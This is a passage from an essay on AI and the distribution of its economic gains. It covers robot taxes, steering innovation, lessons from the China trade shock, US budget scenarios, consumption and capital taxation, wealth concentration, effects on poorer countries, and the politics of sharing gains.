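Their formula sets a higher robot tax when an extra dollar spent on robots widens wage gaps more, and when the income tax already discourages a lot of work. One version holds the distribution of living standards fixed and tests whether a robot tax could achieve it at a lower cost, so no one has to choose a degree of inequality aversion.

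The resulting taxes are small. The robot tax is between 3.78 and 6.42 percent in the 2022 draft. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports 1 to 3.7 percent for the published version, and 0.03 to 0.11 percent for a tax on trade. Werning told him that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

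In a 2018 version of the paper, Costinot and Werning come close to endorsing "maximise first". They find that technological progress is "always welcome" even when the government has only limited taxes, provided it uses them well. They acknowledge that if the government has no way to redistribute, a society may reasonably prefer to keep the old technology.

Their estimates don't apply to AI. They rely on evidence from 1990 to 2007 about American factory robots, which widened wage gaps. In the extreme scenario for 2030, pay falls in office jobs and rises for cleaners and builders. If AI narrowed wage gaps in this way, the same formula could imply a subsidy. The formula also ignores which people have lost, so it would imply no correction if an accountant and an electrician swapped incomes. And the model assumes that firms supplying the new technology make no profit, so it leaves out the owners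 who receive most of the gains in the extreme scenario.

### Steering innovation

Governments could also influence which technologies companies develop. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz look for the innovations that help workers most. They favour those that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, raise the pay of poorer workers, and increase demand for labour-intensive goods. An AI system that lets a nursing assistant do some of a nurse's work could raise the assistant's pay. A voice system that replaces a receptionist at a slightly lower cost takes away a job and adds little output. Subsidising research into the first kind of system might do more for workers than compensating the receptionist afterwards.

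Steering technology is worth more when the safety net works badly. As technology lowers the value of labour, the benefits of steering grow at first but eventually shrink, because protecting wages matters less when they are a small part of income. Korinek and Stiglitz think policy should then shift towards redistribution.

It is hard to predict which innovations will help workers. A coding assistant makes a programmer more productive, but it also lets her employer do the same work with fewer programmers. Whether programmers gain depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper.

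Anthropic (2026) cites this research in its economic policy framework. If unemployment reached about 10 percent and the economy couldn't adapt, the company would support government rules and incentives, applied equally to all firms, to manage the pace of displacement. But unemployment would already be at recession level by then, and many of the people these rules are meant to protect would have lost their jobs.

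### What happened after the China shock

The surge of Chinese imports after 2000 tested the promise that gains would later be shared with the people who lost. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) summarises research finding that the surge eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated that consumers gained about $400,000 from lower prices for each job lost, so the winners could probably have compensated the losers.

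When the United States imported more from China, the gains mostly didn't reach the people who lost. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) compared places whose industries faced more Chinese competition with places that faced less. For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual household wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by only about $58 per person, roughly a tenth as much. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, accounted for about 23 cents of the $58. Most of the rest came from health care, retirement, disability and other general programmes.

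The losses also lasted. In a 2021 follow-up, the same economists found that employment rates and incomes in the most exposed places were still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the surge levelled off. Average real incomes had probably fallen in many places, even allowing for cheaper goods. A later study by Autor and colleagues (2025), which Dynan and colleagues also describe, found that employment in exposed places had generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people had started working there. Few of the people who had lost their jobs had returned to work, which local employment figures alone would not show.

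Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 and over could also get wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. An accountant who went from $90,000 to $50,000 would lose $40,000 a year, but the programme capped payments at $10,000 in total. Studies found that wage insurance helped people return to work sooner, but the programme lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim it.

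Congress did act when the pandemic put millions of people out of work in 2020. It sent cheques to most households and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Poverty, measured after taxes and benefits, fell from about 12 to 9 percent that year. The pandemic hit the whole country within weeks, and everyone knew the cause. The China shock, by contrast, was slow and local, and Dynan and colleagues note that much of the policy discussion began only after the damage had become entrenched. AI would affect offices across the country, so the losses may attract attention sooner. But if firms mainly stop hiring, the losses could be as hard to see as they were in factory towns.

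### What the US budget would collect

Dynan and colleagues project the federal budget over 30 years under four scenarios, assuming that Congress changes nothing. Without additional effects from AI, federal debt rises from 101 to 175 percent of GDP. The last column shows how far below 175 percent the debt ends in each scenario, in percentage points.

| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt |
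|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for everyone | 16% | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 |
| More inequality | 16% | Richest fifth | 49 |
| Inequality and job losses | 16% | Richest fifth | about 49 |
| Capital wins | 35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 |

The "capital wins" scenario adds about twice as much output as the previous two scenarios but doesn't reduce debt any further, because the government taxes capital income more lightly. Households in the richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent. Dynan and colleagues estimate a rate of about 10 percent on capital income that just covers the cost of new investment, and 28 percent on other returns on capital. They average the two rates and subtract an allowance for evasion to get 15 percent. If workers in the richest fifth shared the extra income with capital owners, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49.

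About 30 of the 39 points of improvement in the first row come from spending that doesn't keep up with the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow faster than prices. The budget improves largely because the government shares less of the growth. If Congress raised spending to keep pace, much of the improvement would disappear.

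In the extreme scenario for 2030, capital income rises by 32.6 points, on a scale where total income without AI is 100. Taxing that increase at the same 15 percent rate would raise roughly 5 points, but repaying every worker who loses would take 8 or 9. To cover the whole amount, the government would need to tax the extra capital income at about 25 to 29 percent, which is higher than the present rate but not extraordinary, if the tax didn't shrink that income.

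A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, would avoid the need to identify who lost. But Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. That is more than 11 percent of GDP in the extreme scenario, well above the 6 to 7 percent needed to compensate the workers who lose. It would also replace only a sixth of the income of an accountant who had lost a $90,000 salary. Basic income is therefore better suited to guaranteeing a minimum than to compensating people for their losses.

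### Taxes for an economy with less labour

Governments now raise much of their revenue from wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise, as a share of total output:

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when a tax lowers their pay. With ε at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

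| Labour share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

All US taxes now raise about 25 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, labour's share is about 45 percent, so a labour tax could still raise 25 percent of GDP in principle. It could even raise more money than before, since 37 percent of an economy a third larger is more than 46 percent of the old one. Wages would become too small a tax base only if labour's share fell much further.

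Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. If a government adds 25 percent to all prices, someone with $100 can buy goods that used to cost $80. A 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth would have the same effect. Unlike a tax on the income from capital, a steady consumption tax doesn't penalise people for saving, because they pay the same rate whenever they spend. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes.

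Under this reasoning, proposals that sound alike deserve different treatment. A tax on the AI services that households buy is a consumption tax. A tax on computing hardware makes investment more expensive, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid it while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They also favour heavy taxes on rents, which are returns beyond what it takes to persuade someone to invest. A tax on an AI company's monopoly profits may therefore do little harm, although such profits are hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks.

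They also consider an economy further in the future, in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything, leaving little for people to consume. In that economy, they would tax the capital itself each year at the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. They compare this to harvesting, since a heavier tax gives people more now but leaves less to grow.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare about a dozen proposals and put more emphasis on capital. Once AI can do every essential task, they expect the supply of computing hardware and robots to limit production, and the owners of this capital to receive nearly all income. They conclude that only policies that share this income more widely can reduce inequality for long. Two examples are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share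 of ownership, and a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income.

Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving decisions out of their framework, so they can't estimate how much a capital tax would reduce investment. Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes mainly because of that effect. The two papers agree more about ownership, since Korinek and Lockwood also recommend public investment funds and broad shareholding as preparation. Shares give people an income from capital without a tax on the return to saving, although the government still has to pay for the shares. Even modest shares could make a large difference. In the society of a hundred people, the extreme scenario became an improvement at high inequality aversion once workers owned a fifth of the capital.

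### A tax that leaves every worker better off

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) look for taxes that would make AI a Pareto improvement among workers. Their model has three kinds of labour. Substitutable workers, such as translators, do tasks that AI can take over. Complementary workers, such as AI engineers, help build AI and have skills that are also valuable elsewhere. Other workers, such as nurses, neither build AI nor compete with it.

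Substitutable workers have to match the price of AI, so their wages fall as AI improves. Engineers' wages rise faster than GDP because every industry has to compete with AI companies for engineers. The example below applies the model to three groups of equal size, each earning 100 at the start. All three groups contribute equally to making ordinary goods, and engineers and substitutable workers contribute equally to building AI.

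| Stage | Substitutable workers | Engineers | Other workers | Tax on engineers to restore the first group to 100 | Tax on engineers to share gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Partly automated | 69 | 139 | 104 | 22% | 25% |
| All their old tasks automated | 55 | 165 | 110 | 27% | 33% |
| Much better AI | 75 | 225 | 150 | 11% | 33% |

If the government aims only to prevent losses, the tax on the winners rises and then falls, because the economy eventually grows enough to make compensation cheap. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that rises with AI's productivity and stays high. A government that has promised only to prevent losses could therefore cut taxes on the winners while inequality remained large.

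Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI. It charges more than competing companies would, so AI spreads more slowly and wages change less. Early on, its profits grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, so a tax on profits alone can't compensate the workers and engineers must also contribute, but later the profits are large enough. Promising to compensate workers from AI companies' profits is therefore risky, because the workers may need the money before the companies have earned it.

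These taxes cause no waste in the model because everyone works the same amount whatever they take home. Real engineers might work less or move abroad. The model also leaves out ordinary capital, so it has no data centre owners to tax.

### Whether a few people will own nearly everything

All these proposals become harder to carry out if capital ends up with very few people. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, forecasts that it will. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital no longer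 has this effect, and wealth can keep becoming more concentrated.

Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, US income before redistribution is 0.42, wealth is 0.75 and shares in public companies are above 0.9. Poorer families often hold their wealth in a house, which contributes nothing to building robots. Many AI companies are private, so most people can't invest in them. Small differences in returns also compound. If one family has a thousand times as much wealth as another, and the richer family's wealth grows 8 percent a year while the poorer family's grows 5 percent, the richer family will have about 4,000 times as much after fifty years. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

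Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income is unlikely to approach 100 percent. Capital could become much easier to substitute for labour, and its share could rise to 70 percent and then stop. For the share to approach 100 percent, either people must have no advantage over machines in any task, or investors must keep finding it worthwhile to add capital forever. But the rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes last year's chips obsolete, which raises the return investors need. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent on top, each new machine has to return 33 percent a year, however many machines there already are.

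His objection to the tax matters more for the coming decades. Suppose savers insist on 4 percent after tax. If the government takes half of the return, they invest only where they can earn 8 percent before tax. Firms therefore build fewer machines and workers produce less, so wages fall. In the simplest version of this theory, workers eventually lose more in wages than the tax raises, even if the government gives them all the revenue. A tax in every country would keep capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less.

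That is a strong argument against relying on a high tax on all capital while wages still matter. It is weaker against taxes on monopoly profits or existing wealth, and it assumes that saving responds almost without limit to returns. It doesn't apply to a steady consumption tax. In a note added to the essay, Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would be efficient in a fully automated economy, but point out that it would still let ownership become completely concentrated.

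ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, rejects the forecast in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. It expects displaced workers to find new occupations, as they have before. It also calculates that tax revenue would be below its starting level after ten years only if labour's share fell from 57 to about 21 percent, because the economy would grow in the meantime.

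The figure of 21 percent is misleading. It implies growth of about 4.4 percent a year, which is close to US growth before adjusting for inflation. With real growth of 2 percent, the same method gives a labour share of about 39 percent. That would still be a very large fall, so ITIF is probably right that tax revenue won't collapse soon. But revenue can hold steady while the cost of supporting displaced workers rises, and a stable tax base doesn't guarantee that those workers receive any money.

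### Losers in other countries

Everything so far assumes that the winners and losers pay taxes to the same government. The Philippines employs about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of it for American companies. If an American bank replaces its agents in Manila with AI, its shareholders and customers gain. A compensation test that counts only Americans includes this gain but not the agents' losses. The US government could tax the bank, but no American programme would send the agents any of the money. The Philippine government can't tax profits that the bank earns in the United States.

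Many of the losers may have no programme at home either. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization finding that only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection. Foreign aid is much too small to fill the gap. Rich donor countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in 2024, while compensating American workers alone would take 6 to 7 percent of US GDP in the extreme scenario.

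AI may also widen the gap between countries. Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2025) modelled its effects on the world economy and found that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in rich countries as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access to technology would help poor countries, but probably not enough to close the gap. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse the long trend of poorer countries catching up.

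Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries have grown quickly by bringing in equipment and techniques that make their workers more productive, but if machines can run without workers, investors have less reason to build factories where labour is cheap. Natural resources wouldn't make up for the lost investment, since they earn only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. Growiec and colleagues note that income from AI has the same effect on inequality within a country whether it goes to foreigners or to autonomous machines, because nobody in the country receives it.

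Taxing the winners is also harder when they can choose where to invest. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on large companies' profits. But in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main provisions, and most of the leading AI companies are American. People in poor countries may still gain as users of cheap or free AI services, for instance by getting medical advice they could never have afforded, but this wouldn't replace a salary.

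### Whether the winners will agree to share

"Maximise first, share later" also works only if people can still insist on sharing later. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the owners of a new technology rarely share its gains unless other groups have enough power to make them, as British workers eventually did. Those workers had power partly because their strikes could stop a factory. If AI can run an office, a strike by office workers will cost its owner little. By then, the owners of AI may also have gained more influence over elections, the media and public opinion.

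Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, and think sharing the gains could become easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and because inherited capital seems less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people who aren't needed for production could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, though a society that relied on this would be dangerous. People don't have to be economically useful to vote, and pensioners already have a great deal of political influence without working. But pensioners are defending existing benefits, while displaced office workers would have to win new ones.

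Sharing the gains may be easier to set up before they arrive. Dynan and colleagues warn that if governments wait for proof that income is going mainly to capital, the owners of capital may be powerful enough to block a response. They suggest starting with small programmes that a government could expand later, such as a new version of Trade Adjustment Assistance or a public fund that buys shares. Congress could also pass a law that automatically starts payments once unemployment has stayed above a set level, or share purchases once capital's portion of national income passes a threshold. A later Congress could repeal the law, but opponents would need enough votes to do so.
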